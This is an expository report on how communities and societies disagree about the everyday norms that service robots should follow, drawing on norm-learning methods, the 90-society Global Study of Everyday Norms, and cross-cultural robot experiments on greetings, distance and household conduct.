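# Disagreement between communities over the norms robots should follow in shared settings

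## Learning norms from people's reports, and where communities disagree

Robots that work around people in hospitals, care homes, shops and private houses have to follow social norms as well as do their jobs. A nursing robot, for example, should deliver medicine on time without entering bedrooms unannounced. Few of these norms are written down, so researchers often ask people what behaviour is appropriate in a given place and build the answers into the robot. But the answers vary with country, region, age, profession and household, and a robot in a shared room can usually act on only one of them. Somebody therefore has to decide whose answers count and how to combine them.

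### Norms, settings and communities

A norm is a community's shared expectation that people should or should not do something in a given setting, backed by disapproval of those who break it. A setting is a recognisable kind of place and occasion, such as a hospital corridor or a dinner at home. A community may be as small as a household or a ward, or as large as a nation.

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) count something as a norm only if enough members of the community follow it and enough of them demand it of one another. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but taking milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people do not demand it of each other. They do not require punishment, so a norm that nobody has ever had to enforce is still a norm, though disapproval is the usual sign that someone has broken one.

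Neither condition makes sense until someone names the community, because "enough" has to mean enough of some group. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, made this explicit by writing a norm as a list of five things:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is the instruction together with its force, which ranges from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription. P is the extent to which the community obeys. On an imagined ward, for example, keeping quiet in a patient's room might have a force of 0.8 among the nurses, with 95% complying. Both numbers may be different for another community.

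Neither version of the definition specifies how many people are enough. A single number for force can also hide disagreement. If half of a community demands an act and the other half forbids it just as strongly, the average force is 0, the same as for an act nobody minds either way. Malle and colleagues let the robot store an interval instead of a single value, which helps somewhat, but a wide interval can mean either that people disagree or that only a few have answered.

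The robot's designers collect norm reports. A norm report is one person's statement or rating of how appropriate a behaviour is in a setting. It can be a sentence or a choice from a list, as when Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures*, asked Chinese and American respondents to pick the action a household robot should take. Often it is an appropriateness rating, a number on a scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. A report is only evidence about a norm, because the person who gives it may misjudge what everyone else expects or present a personal preference as a rule.

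### From reports to a working robot

The 2020 method begins with a decision about the robot's role and its "community of deployment", after which researchers identify that community's norms. In a first trial, Malle and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach and a boardroom. Each person had up to 60 seconds per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or, in the other half of the experiment, "not allowed to do here". Most of the common norms were specific to one scene. Of the 80 most common prescriptions (ten for each of eight scenes), 70 appeared in only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions.

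Agreement depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When people listed norms from memory, only the top few drew wide agreement. When another 100 people saw a list and pressed Yes or No, nearly all recognised the prescriptions that belonged to the scene. But they also accepted about half of the prescriptions the researchers had borrowed from other scenes, so some of the agreement may just reflect a willingness to press Yes.

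For a real nursing robot, the researchers would add training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. All this goes into a Starting Norm Base, in effect a large table that gives each action a force in each context. Planning software then searches for the way to do the task that violates the norms least, counting violations of stronger norms as worse. Efficiency goes into the same table. "Be efficient" might be a mild prescription with a force of 0.3, which a stronger demand for politeness can outweigh.

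People then correct the software in what the paper calls a Norm-Learning Game. A teacher tells the software that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants medication taken to Ms. Jones. The software proposes steps, and people from the community where the robot will work comment on them. They can tell it that it has mistaken the setting, missed a norm (pain medication needs the chief physician's permission) or got its priorities wrong (it should announce itself first, even if the door is open). The game starts as text and moves to virtual reality. A physical robot enters the building only after the software has done well there.

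This scheme had not been fully tested by 2020, but later work has tested parts of it. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), a simulated robot learned from a mixture of instructions and evaluations of its performance to cross a grid of rooms with few norm violations. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* found that 89.5% of people who taught a simulated healthcare robot used the same mixture unprompted. Both results concern how people teach a robot, and neither shows what it should do when two teachers' lessons conflict.

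The robot Malle and colleagues describe could compare feedback from all its teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification, and the teachers might then discuss the matter in their community. That seems right for slips and for questions people have never thought through, but it helps less when two groups have considered the question and still disagree. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) uses Dempster-Shafer theory to combine people's statements, which distinguishes "no evidence either way" from "evidence against". This kind of pooling suits reports about the same norms. If the reports come from communities with different norms, the combined result may not fit any of them.

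### Whose community?

In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle said a robot should learn what a newborn learns, "obviously, the norms of its community". He also argued on practical grounds that robots will have narrow roles, so an elder-care robot need only know how to behave in a senior home, not in a kindergarten.

The argument does cut down the number of settings. It does not cut down the number of communities in each one. A senior home contains residents from several generations, their visiting children, nurses, cleaners and perhaps a chaplain, and a newborn's household is a poor model for that. (Malle was aware of the difficulty. A note to the article points to work by the roboticist AJung Moon on groups with different values, which includes the question of what a delivery robot should do when a person wants the same lift.)

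People in a shared place can follow different norms without disagreeing about them. In a classroom, the teacher and the students follow different norms, but everyone in the room would agree on what each may do. The submitted draft of *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* warns that a robot learning by observation alone would conclude that the teacher breaks the norms. People disagree when they give different answers about what the same person, in the same role, may do on the same occasion.

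Tests of norm learning mostly leave out disagreement between communities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) open *NormGym* with the example of a care home, where a newcomer has to learn unwritten rules about the television and the snack queue. In their simulated communities, one hidden norm binds everyone and never changes. Even so, the best language model they tested, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without a violation in only 55.3% of runs. When the researchers told another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the norm, its rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of the difficulty lay in discovering the norm. They list multiple and changing norms among the complications that real settings would add. *NormAct* (2026) also pairs each scenario with one applicable unstated norm. *LUDIUS* (2026) comes a little closer. It gives a household robot the rules of the house and then reverses them in 11 episodes to test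 whether the robot follows the house's rules or falls back on custom, but the house still has a single set of rules.

People in one place also have different roles in relation to the robot. The user is the person it is serving or taking instructions from. A bystander shares the space but hasn't chosen to use the robot. The operator is the organisation that deploys the robot and sets its instructions. When a care-home resident asks the robot for tea at eleven at night, she is the user, her sleeping roommate is a bystander, and the home is the operator. Even if the two residents grew up in the same street, they may report different norms about late-night errands, because the user gets her tea while her roommate has to put up with the noise. The home can also set house rules without involving either resident.

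### Four reasons why two ratings differ

When one person rates a robot's action high and another rates it low, they may hold different norms. For example, one family clears each plate as its owner finishes, while the family next door considers it rude to clear a plate while anyone is still eating. A robot that follows one family's norm will offend the other. *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment* (2023) looks for such conflicts between American and Chinese norms. It matches norms for similar situations and records a contradiction where the two cultures pass contrasting judgments on the same action.

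Communities may also share the same concerns but weigh them differently. Two flatmates may both like a clean floor and a quiet evening, but only one would put up with a robot vacuum at nine o'clock. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the variation between societies to how highly each ranks moral concerns such as care. According to Mälardalen University's announcement of the research, *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), societies that stress tradition and group loyalty are stricter about vulgar behaviour even when it harms nobody.

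A difference in weight can look like a clash when it is not one. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) borrows country scores from the Moral Machine Experiment, in which some 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The midpoint of each scale marks the median country's strength of preference and not indifference, so two countries can score far apart while both prefer, say, to save the larger group. (Forced choices about deaths are a long way from vacuum cleaners. The scores illustrate the form such differences take, and probably not their size in daily life.)

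One way to tell a difference in weights from a difference in norms is to change the stakes. The flatmates would agree about running a vacuum at noon or at three in the morning, and disagree only about the hours in between. It is harder to think of a change in timing or urgency that would make the two families agree about the plates. The distinction is not sharp, since a household that has always put quiet first may end up with an absolute rule against evening noise.

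People can also rate the same behavior differently because they hold different beliefs about the facts. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, describe a robot that serves food in a living room, which one person finds appropriate and another finds unsafe around an animal or children. They treat this as a difference in personal preference, and it may be one. But if the second person expects the dog to leap at the tray, and the first knows that the dog is old and will sleep through the meal, the two want the same thing and could resolve their disagreement by watching the dog for an evening.

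Finally, people use rating scales differently. On a five-point scale, one of two sisters might give a robot in their parents' house 5 for knocking and 3 for walking straight in, while the other gives 4 and 2. Both prefer knocking by the same margin, but the second marks lower. Ozbey and colleagues allow for this in their model, which predicts a rating from how a given person responds to a given scene and action, plus three offsets, b_u + b_i + b, for the person, the scene and the data as a whole. The person's offset, b_u, absorbs a habit of marking high or low, but it would also absorb a sincere objection. Someone who rates every robot action low may be a harsh rater, or may not want robots in the house.

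Real ratings mix all four. In a set of 9,238 ratings of robot actions in simulated living rooms, from 444 people, adding person-specific terms to each of five base models raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from about 0.3 to between 0.53 and 0.57. So a good part of the disagreement reflects consistent differences between raters rather than noise. However, the offsets and the terms for personal taste were added together, so we cannot tell from the gain how much of it comes from some people rating more harshly and how much from real differences about what robots should do.

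### A name in a waiting room

A clinic has a robot that tells patients when the doctor is ready, either by calling their name or by showing a number on its screen. Some patients regard a name as ordinary courtesy and a number as cold, while others do not want the room to know who they are. The patient being called is the user, everyone else waiting is a bystander, and the clinic is the operator. Part of the disagreement may be factual, since patients who see no harm in names may never have considered that a neighbour or an employer could be in the room.

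The robot's designers could average across groups by collecting ratings from all the groups concerned, taking the mean for each way of calling patients, and having the robot use the higher-scoring one for everybody. Ozbey and colleagues point out that much existing work does something like this, because it trains robots on already averaged ratings. Every report then has some influence, but the mean may describe an attitude that no group in the room holds.

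Alternatively, the robot could follow the local majority, the view of more than half of the people counted as belonging to the place where it works. If most people at this clinic favour names, it calls patients by name. This policy respects local custom and is easy to explain, but someone has to decide who belongs to a waiting room when the receptionist is there every day and a given patient perhaps twice a year.

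The robot could also adapt to each patient, calling Mrs. Ahmed by name and the man beside her by number. But where most people answer to their names, a number marks out the person who asked for one. Some objectors may also not be asking for an exemption. Malle and colleagues define a norm as something people demand of each other, and a patient who believes a clinic should never announce anyone's name will still object when the robot calls out Mrs. Ahmed's.

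## How much everyday norms differ between societies

The clinic's robot might work in Stockholm or in Addis Ababa. Its designers could reuse most of their norm reports if norms depended mainly on the act and the setting, but they would have to collect new reports in each city if norms changed completely with the country. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers have to ask people in many countries about the same acts in the same settings.

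### The behaviour-by-situation grid

Price and Bouffard (1974), in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, asked 52 undergraduates how appropriate each of 15 ordinary behaviours was in each of 15 situations. The behaviours included talking, eating, belching and crying.

Because the ratings cover every behaviour in every situation, researchers can work out where the differences between them come from. Some behaviours get low ratings in almost every situation. Some situations have high situational constraint, meaning that people consider few behaviours appropriate there. The remaining differences come from interactions, which depend on the particular pairing of behaviour and situation. For example, crying is unwelcome in most places and a funeral rules out most behaviours, so both averages would wrongly suggest that crying at a funeral is inappropriate.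 In the students' ratings, behaviours, situations and interactions each accounted for a substantial share of the variation. A companion study by Price, *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, used similar ratings to group behaviours into four clusters and situations into another four, and found that some kinds of behaviour suited only some kinds of situation.

The Starting Norm Base that Malle and colleagues proposed for robots, with a force for each action in each context, is a grid of this sort. One group of students can fill it in for one community. When researchers repeat the exercise in several countries, they can break each rating down further:

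rating = general level + behaviour + situation + (behaviour × situation) + society + person + remainder

The society term is positive if a country's people rate everything a little higher than others do, and the person term is positive if an individual does. Societies can also differ in single cells of the grid. For example, people in one country might tolerate eating in public but mind it on a bus. A robot moved to another country could handle a general difference by shifting all its ratings at once, but it would have to learn exceptions, such as eating on a bus, individually.

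### Ninety societies

The Global Study of Everyday Norms, by Eriksson and colleagues, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. It covered 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations: a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a public park, a pavement, a bus, a cinema and a party. The situations and 12 of the behaviours came from an earlier survey of 33 nations. The researchers added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone.

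Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. The researchers recoded the scale to run from −2.5 to 2.5, so a negative number means inappropriate. Smaller random groups said what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved: that the behaviour was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate, or that it lacked sense. (They could also answer that nobody would disapprove, or name something else.)

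Participants also responded to nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. The researchers used the answers to calculate a score for "individualistic morality", the priority people give to care, fairness and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. The main results use data from the 17,288 people in 71 societies whose responses arrived by a deadline set in advance. The full sample gave similar results.

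Norms varied far more across situations than across societies. Mälardalen University's announcement gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people everywhere disapprove of at a funeral and accept on the street. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that behaviour people considered inappropriate in rural Bangladesh was typically considered inappropriate in urban Australia too. The pattern had changed little in twenty years.

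However, how much the situation matters depends partly on which situations and behaviours are in the grid. The grid covers a wide range, including both funerals and parties, and both shouting and talking. A robot usually has to choose between more similar options, such as knocking or calling out, or stopping one metre or two from a stranger. The differences between these acts would be smaller, so the country might account for a larger share of the variation.

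Societies also agreed about why a behaviour might be objectionable. Eriksson and colleagues split the societies into a more and a less individualistic half and compared the concerns each half had about the 150 combinations. The correlations were 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense. Both halves considered kissing in a job interview vulgar and laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate. Because each half pools a very large number of people, one country could still see a behaviour quite differently from the rest of its half. The survey could hardly have detected such a difference, because each combination received only 326 ratings of concerns on average, fewer than five per society.

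Societies differed in how much weight they gave each concern. To measure this, the researchers fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows every society, person, behaviour and cell of the grid to have its own baseline. The model predicted each rating from the concerns a behaviour raises, the individualistic morality of the society and of the respondent, and the respondent's age and gender. It also allowed the effect of each concern to vary with the society's morality.

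More individualistic societies were more permissive overall, and individualistic morality alone accounted for 57% of the variation in societies' average ratings. The difference in permissiveness was greatest for vulgar behaviour and smaller for inconsiderate behaviour, and individualistic societies were stricter about some behaviours in some settings. The researchers give the example that societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies have looser norms about laughing in the park.

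People did not always report these weights accurately. The researchers compared how much each concern lowered a society's ratings with how relevant its people said the concern was to them. The two correlated strongly for inconsiderateness (0.84) but only weakly for vulgarity (0.37) and lacking sense (0.25). So a designer who wants to know how people in a new country would react to vulgar jokes from a robot would learn much more by asking them to rate specific jokes than by asking how much they mind vulgarity.

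### Taking a robot abroad

The model's coefficients give a rough forecast of what happens when a robot moves. If M is a society's individualistic morality, the predicted difference between two societies' ratings of the same cell is

Δrating = ΔM × (0.28 + 0.04V − 0.09I − 0.10Iₛ − 0.07Lₛ)

V and I stand for how vulgar and how inconsiderate people find the behaviour compared with other behaviours. Iₛ and Lₛ stand for how much more inconsiderate and how much more senseless it seems in this setting than elsewhere. For an average behaviour in an average setting, all four are zero and only the 0.28 is left.

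Ethiopia had the lowest morality score, −1.9, and Sweden the highest, 1.3. If a robot moved from Sweden to Ethiopia, ratings of its acts should therefore fall by about 0.28 × 3.2 = 0.9 points on a scale five points wide. An act that Swedes rate at 2 would fall to about 1.1 and still be appropriate. An act they rate at −1 would become more clearly wrong, but the robot would already be avoiding it. The problem would be acts rated slightly above zero. The robot does an act that Swedes rate at 0.5, but in Ethiopia the rating would drop to −0.4. Most moves would be between countries with much closer scores, so fewer acts would switch between appropriate and inappropriate.

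Eriksson and colleagues give similar advice to emigrants. Anyone unsure about a mundane behaviour can usually rely on the norms of their home society. Those who move to a less individualistic society should expect somewhat stricter norms, more so for vulgar than for inconsiderate behaviour.

Whether people find an act vulgar depends mostly on the behaviour itself, which explained 91% of the variation in that concern. Behaviour alone explained only 40% of the variation for inconsiderateness and 21% for lacking sense. One country-wide setting for vulgar language might therefore serve a robot fairly well wherever it operates in that country, but a single setting for noise would not, because noise that is harmless in a park can ruin a film.

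Where a society goes its own way in a single cell, the forecast is no help. The main model has no term for such exceptions, so they end up in its error. A small average difference can also conceal several of them. Suppose a companion robot goes out with an elderly man in two countries, where people would give its behaviour these ratings (the numbers are invented):

| What the robot does | Country A | Country B |
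|---|---|---|
| Chats in the park | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Answers a question on the bus | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Comments on the film at the cinema | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Laughs out loud on the pavement | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The two countries' averages are almost the same, but a robot that followed country A's norms in country B would embarrass the man on the pavement and be oddly quiet in the cinema. Averaging the ratings across the two countries would not solve the problem. The combined ratings are −0.15 for the cinema and 0.1 for the pavement, so the robot would stay silent at films and laugh in the street in both countries. People in country A want this, but people in country B would object to both behaviours.

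Using Country B's own ratings would fix both mistakes, but a national average still may not match the majority view where the robot works. If 40% of people rate an act 2.5 and the other 60% rate it −0.5, the average is 0.7, although most people consider the act slightly inappropriate. To follow the majority, a robot needs the individual ratings behind each cell, preferably from the town where it works.

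Some cells in the published matrix of norms by society are based on very few ratings. Each cell averages 54.3 raters, but the number ranges from 1 to 217, so some averages reflect only one person's opinion. If individual ratings in a cell have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is plausible for a six-point scale, the average of 54 ratings has a margin of error of about ±0.4. That is precise enough to show a worldwide pattern, but not to tell whether a cell near zero is truly positive or negative.

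Other cells are empty because the researchers, to satisfy local ethics review, left out the questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and about kissing and flirting in Kuwait. These gaps are unlikely to be random, since people may well object strongly to a behaviour that researchers can't ask about in their society. A robot that filled the gaps with the worldwide average could badly misjudge what is acceptable, so it has reason to hold back until someone local has been consulted.

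The grid also leaves out most of the places where this report's robots would work. None of its ten situations is a home, a hospital, a care home or a place of worship. Respondents also judged the behavior of other people rather than robots. Some contexts in the survey varied who was acting or watching, for example the actor's gender, but Eriksson and colleagues left these for a later publication, and replacing the person with a machine is a much bigger change.

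Novelty might also matter. Worldwide, people rated behaviours as more appropriate when they thought they were more common (a correlation of 0.84), and more individualistic societies judged uncommon behaviour more harshly. Almost everything a robot does in public is still uncommon. If the same tendency extends to robots, the societies that are most relaxed about people might be less relaxed about machines than one would expect from their average ratings. Nobody has tested this with the grid.

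### Who answered

The study used convenience samples, not cross-sections of each country. The respondents' average age was 27, and at least 55% were students. Eriksson and colleagues recruited them through whatever channels their local collaborators had, including email, social media and survey companies. To check whether the samples held typical values, they compared them with representative surveys. Across countries, the two sources correlated at 0.72 for attitudes to matters such as divorce and abortion, and at 0.81 for religious belief. Students and non-students also had similar levels of individualistic morality.

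Those checks are more reassuring about broad moral values than about everyday norms, such as whether it is rude to use a phone on a bus. The model adjusts for age, but it can't supply the views of older people, who hardly appear in the data. A designer preparing a robot for a care home in any of the 90 societies would learn mainly what people much younger than the residents think.

Only 15,599 of the 25,422 respondents passed an attention check, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. Careless answers blur the differences between cells, so they could make a country appear to have weaker norms than it does. The main results held when the researchers kept only the respondents who had passed. They also held when the researchers adjusted for national income, education and urban or rural background, and for neighbouring countries, or countries with related languages, not being independent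 cases.

### Whether a 4 means the same everywhere

Even with perfect samples, comparisons between countries depend on people everywhere understanding the questions and using the scale in the same way. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. A questionnaire has it if people with the same underlying attitude would tend to give the same answers, whichever society they come from.

Eriksson and colleagues tested whether their nine moral dilemmas measured morality in the same way across societies. The items related to one another in the same way across societies, which is the first requirement (configural invariance). But some items were biased in some societies, so people with the same morality could get different scores. For example, "disloyal to their kin" may suggest a worse betrayal where kin includes many cousins than where it means only parents and siblings. The researchers concluded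 that they had not established full invariance and advised caution in comparing societies. The problem affects the morality score, and therefore the 57% and the coefficients in the forecast, but not the finding that societies rank behaviours alike, which rests only on the appropriateness ratings.

Differences in those ratings may partly reflect how people use the scale. *When Difference Doesn't Mean Different* (Moss, 2026), a paper for the survey company Ipsos, describes a country-specific habit of favouring certain points on a scale whatever the question. One country may rate everything lower than another, like the sister in the last section who marked everything a point lower. If people in one country avoid low ratings, the country will look permissive. The society term in the model combines this habit with any real tolerance, so overall permissiveness is the result the habit is most likely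 to distort. It is much less likely to distort the order of behaviours within a country, since a habit of marking high raises the ratings for talking and shouting alike.

A habit of giving high ratings probably can't by itself explain why permissiveness goes with individualistic morality. The dilemmas ask people to choose between two wrongs, and it is hard to see why that habit would lead someone to choose disloyalty over causing pain.

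People may also judge themselves against those around them. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) calls this the reference-group effect and explains it with height. If the average man is 5'8" in one country and 6'0" in another, a man of 5'9" in the first will feel a little tall, and a man of 5'11" in the second will feel a little short. If a survey asked both men whether they were tall, their answers would rank them in the wrong order. The distortion grows with the real difference between the countries.

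Many scholars believe that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but only 42 of 76 published comparisons supported this, about as many as chance would produce. Yet when Heine and colleagues showed a standard questionnaire to 14 academics who specialised in Japan, the experts agreed with the common belief on all 23 items.

They then gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person answered it once as written, once comparing themselves with most Japanese, and once comparing themselves with most North Americans. The expected difference was weak on the original version, large when people compared themselves with the other country, and slightly reversed when they compared themselves with their own compatriots.

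Critics could reply that these comparisons only brought out stereotypes, and two groups of researchers had already argued that Japanese collectivism was an outdated one. So Heine and colleagues also compared people who lived in the same country and presumably judged themselves against the same neighbours. Asian-Canadians scored as more interdependent and less independent than European-Canadians. Japanese who had spent time in the West differed in the expected way from those who had not. But Canadians overall scored higher than the Japanese on both independence and interdependence. The expected pattern appeared only in comparisons within a country, which is hard to explain unless people in the two countries were judging themselves by different standards.

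Later work is divided. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* reports that countries' average self-ratings of conscientiousness did not match behavioural and demographic signs of it, while people's perceptions of national character did. By contrast, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* uses three large international datasets and finds a strong tendency for people in richer countries to rate their own social standing higher, which should not happen if everyone compared themselves only with their neighbours. This is good evidence that local comparison does not erase differences between countries, but weaker evidence that it does not shrink them, because the gaps in national wealth are enormous and people everywhere have some idea of them.

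Appropriateness ratings should be less vulnerable than self-ratings, because a respondent is judging singing on a bus rather than herself. But she may still rate it relative to what she is used to. If people around her rarely do anything shocking in public, singing on a bus might be the worst thing she can think of and get the lowest rating, while someone used to rowdy buses might give it a 3. The reverse could happen in a very strict society, where people might save the lowest rating for acts that would bring the police and rate singing less harshly, even though every passenger would object to it.

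If people do stretch their scales like this, societies will look more alike than they are, and the agreement across the 90 societies partly comes from the scale. The order of behaviours within each society would still hold, because Heine and colleagues' objection applies only to comparisons between groups. So a robot in a new country can probably rely on local ratings to judge that talking on a bus is better than singing there, but it should be less confident that a score of 0.2 means the same thing in both countries.

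Changing the response format may not be enough. *How are personality judgments made* found that the comparison group had the same effect whether people used a seven-point scale or made an either-or choice. Questions about concrete conduct are more promising. Heine and colleagues note that concrete scenarios matched expert opinion about Chinese and American values where ordinary rating scales did not. A robot's designers could ask people in the new country whether they would tell it to stop, complain to the staff or leave the room. The answers would also be closer to what makes something a norm than the ratings Eriksson and colleagues collected, which measured how appropriate people find an act but not what they do when somebody commits it.

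## Cross-cultural experiments on robot distance, greeting, politeness and household conduct

The survey of 90 societies covered people's behaviour. Other researchers have asked about robots, and a few have put people and robots in the same room.

### Household robots in the United States and China

Li and colleagues asked 301 Americans and 435 Chinese about 15 situations in which a household robot can't follow every norm at once. A robot that bursts into a bathroom to rescue its owner, for example, invades her privacy. Participants read two or three possible actions and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The researchers published results for six situations, including these four:

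| What the robot could do | US mean | Chinese mean | Variation explained by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: keep right when someone approaches on the wrong side | 2.65 | 3.34 | 4.1% |
| Hallway: move left to accommodate them | 5.61 | 4.64 | 8.8% |
| Emergency in the bathroom: go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 | 3.9% |
| Emergency in the bathroom: knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 | 1.5% |
| Someone's outfit: judge it honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 | 4.8% |
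| Someone's outfit: judge it tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 | 10.0% |
| Guest's allergy: interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 | 5.7% |
| Guest's allergy: say nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 | 39.0% |

By far the largest difference concerns a robot that overhears, during a dinner party, that a guest may be allergic to the food. Americans firmly rejected saying nothing, and their average rating of silence was about 1.6 standard deviations below the Chinese average, a very large gap for a survey of this kind. The gap would not change what the robot does, because people in both countries gave their highest ratings to telling the owner privately. The Chinese average for silence was close to the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 1.87, so the Chinese participants disagreed with one another about silence more than they favoured it.

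Li and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from beliefs about food allergies, which are less common and taken less seriously in Asian countries. If so, much of the gap is a disagreement about facts rather than manners. The survey could have tested this explanation, because some participants read about a slight allergy and others about a severe one, but the paper does not compare the gap between the two versions.

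Smaller gaps between countries can matter more for a robot's behavior if they change which action people prefer. In the hallway, American and Chinese participants both wanted the robot to make way for the person on the wrong side. Both also thought that a robot ordering groceries should ask how to pay instead of looking up the details in the owner's purchase history. Their preferences differed for the bathroom and the outfit, where Americans wanted the robot to go straight in and to be honest, while Chinese participants wanted it to knock and to be tactful.

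Neither reversal supports a reliable national rule, however. The Chinese preference for knocking was narrow, and the type of emergency explained 10.3% of the variation in ratings, more than the country did. A robot deciding whether to knock on a bathroom door would therefore do better to consider the type of emergency than the country.

Chinese participants' preference for tact or honesty about an outfit depended on who was wearing it. They rated tact well above honesty when the wearer was the robot's owner (5.40 against 4.16) or the owner's friend (5.63 against 4.20), but rated honesty above tact when the wearer was a stranger (5.61 against 4.47). Their honesty rating for strangers was higher than the American average. Who wore the outfit made no significant difference to the Americans. A robot that always favored tact with Chinese users would therefore go against these preferences when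 judging a stranger's outfit.

Li and colleagues link the Chinese ratings for knocking and keeping right to the idea that East Asian societies have stricter norms. But Chinese participants were also more willing to let the robot look up payment details without asking, and the researchers conclude that Chinese people give robots more freedom to decide. A designer who made a robot for China stricter about rules in general would match the participants' answers about knocking and keeping right, but not their answer about payment details.

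The two samples also differed in age and gender. The American participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, averaged 40.6 years old and were about half men. The Chinese participants, recruited on a similar website called Wjx, averaged 30.9 years old and were 36% men. The published comparisons do not adjust for age or gender, so either could explain some of the smaller gaps.

The difference may also partly reflect a tendency among Chinese participants to avoid the ends of the scale. The Chinese average is nearer the midpoint than the American one for six of the eight options in the table, which is consistent with that tendency. It would narrow the gap between the ratings for tact and honesty, but it would not put tact first.

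### Greetings on a screen and a robot in a picture

In *Cross-cultural study on human-robot greeting interaction*, Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2013) faked a video call to get closer to a real meeting than a survey can. They told 61 people, 36 in Egypt and 25 in Japan, that they were about to speak to two robots in a Tokyo laboratory, but played recordings instead, and no participant noticed. One robot bowed, greeted them in Japanese and introduced itself in English with a Japanese accent. The other raised its hand, greeted them in Arabic, spoke English with an Arabic accent and said goodbye with its hand on its heart. Both were the same humanoid, KOBIAN, in different colours.

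Egyptians preferred the Arabic version and felt uncomfortable with the Japanese one, while Japanese participants had the opposite reaction. This supports adapting a robot to its audience, but it is weak evidence about greeting norms because the language, accent and gesture all changed together. Egyptian participants may have been uncomfortable because they didn't understand the words, rather than because they objected to the bow.

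An examiner judged participants' discomfort from signs such as frowning, but Trovato and colleagues note that people frown from incomprehension as well as from anger. Testing a robot that bowed while speaking Arabic would have helped to separate the two. Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is that a robot in Cairo should speak Arabic.

Nationality was also a rough way to divide these participants. Thirteen of the Egyptians spoke Japanese, had been to Japan or were interested in its culture. Twelve of the Japanese lived in Egypt or had an interest in the Middle East. Trovato and colleagues put these people in separate groups, but a robot that chose its greeting by nationality alone could not distinguish them from their compatriots.

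Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a single still image of an autonomous cleaning robot about a metre long and a metre high. Participants read a description of coming across the robot and answered as bystanders. Their ages were much more varied than in most of this research, and about a quarter were 60 or older.

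Germans averaged 5.74 out of 7 and Japanese participants 5.44 when asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. The difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen German would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese participant about 56% of the time. The evidence for this small gap is weak (p = .045) because Zeng and colleagues compared the countries on 21 measures, and about one in twenty such comparisons will pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

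The gaps in fear and perceived threat are better supported. Japanese participants averaged 3.19 for emotional threat and Germans 2.38, a difference of more than half a standard deviation, though both averages were below the midpoint. Both groups averaged 5.04 on the social norms scale.

These results count against the popular belief that the Japanese love robots and Westerners fear them. Trovato and colleagues had cited other evidence against it in 2013, including a finding that many Japanese worry about the emotional side of dealing with robots. A company that relied on the stereotype might send its least cautious cleaning robot to Japan, where this survey suggests people would find it more threatening.

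Zeng and colleagues also used a statistical method that tries to infer causes from survey data. Social norms and trust had the largest positive overall effects on acceptance in both countries. Direct effects of usefulness and interest appeared only among Germans, and direct effects of trust and fear only among Japanese participants. It would be unwise to design a different robot for each country on this basis, because everyone answered all the questions in one sitting and the direction of cause and effect therefore depends on the method's assumptions. For example, people who already accept the robot may be more willing to call it useful.

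None of this establishes how the cleaning robot should behave, because a person can accept its presence in a station and still mind if it interrupts a conversation or comes too close.

### Distance and politeness in person

Social psychologists have found that the distance people keep from one another varies with culture. *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* extends this research to robots that approach groups of people. Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013) used real robots to study cultural differences in distance in *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*. They recruited 12 Arabs and 12 Germans, half of each group women, and used Nao robots, humanoids 56 cm tall.

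In the first task, participants placed one robot beside another as if the two were having a friendly chat. The researchers expected Germans to leave more room than Arabs, but both groups put the robots about 40 cm apart. Participants then arranged the robots again and joined the conversation. This time both groups left about 60 cm between the robots. The Arabs stood an average of 65.8 cm from the robots, and the Germans stood 85.6 cm away.

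That difference is large, about 0.85 standard deviations, but very uncertain because each group had only 12 people. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true gap could plausibly range from almost nothing to 40 cm.

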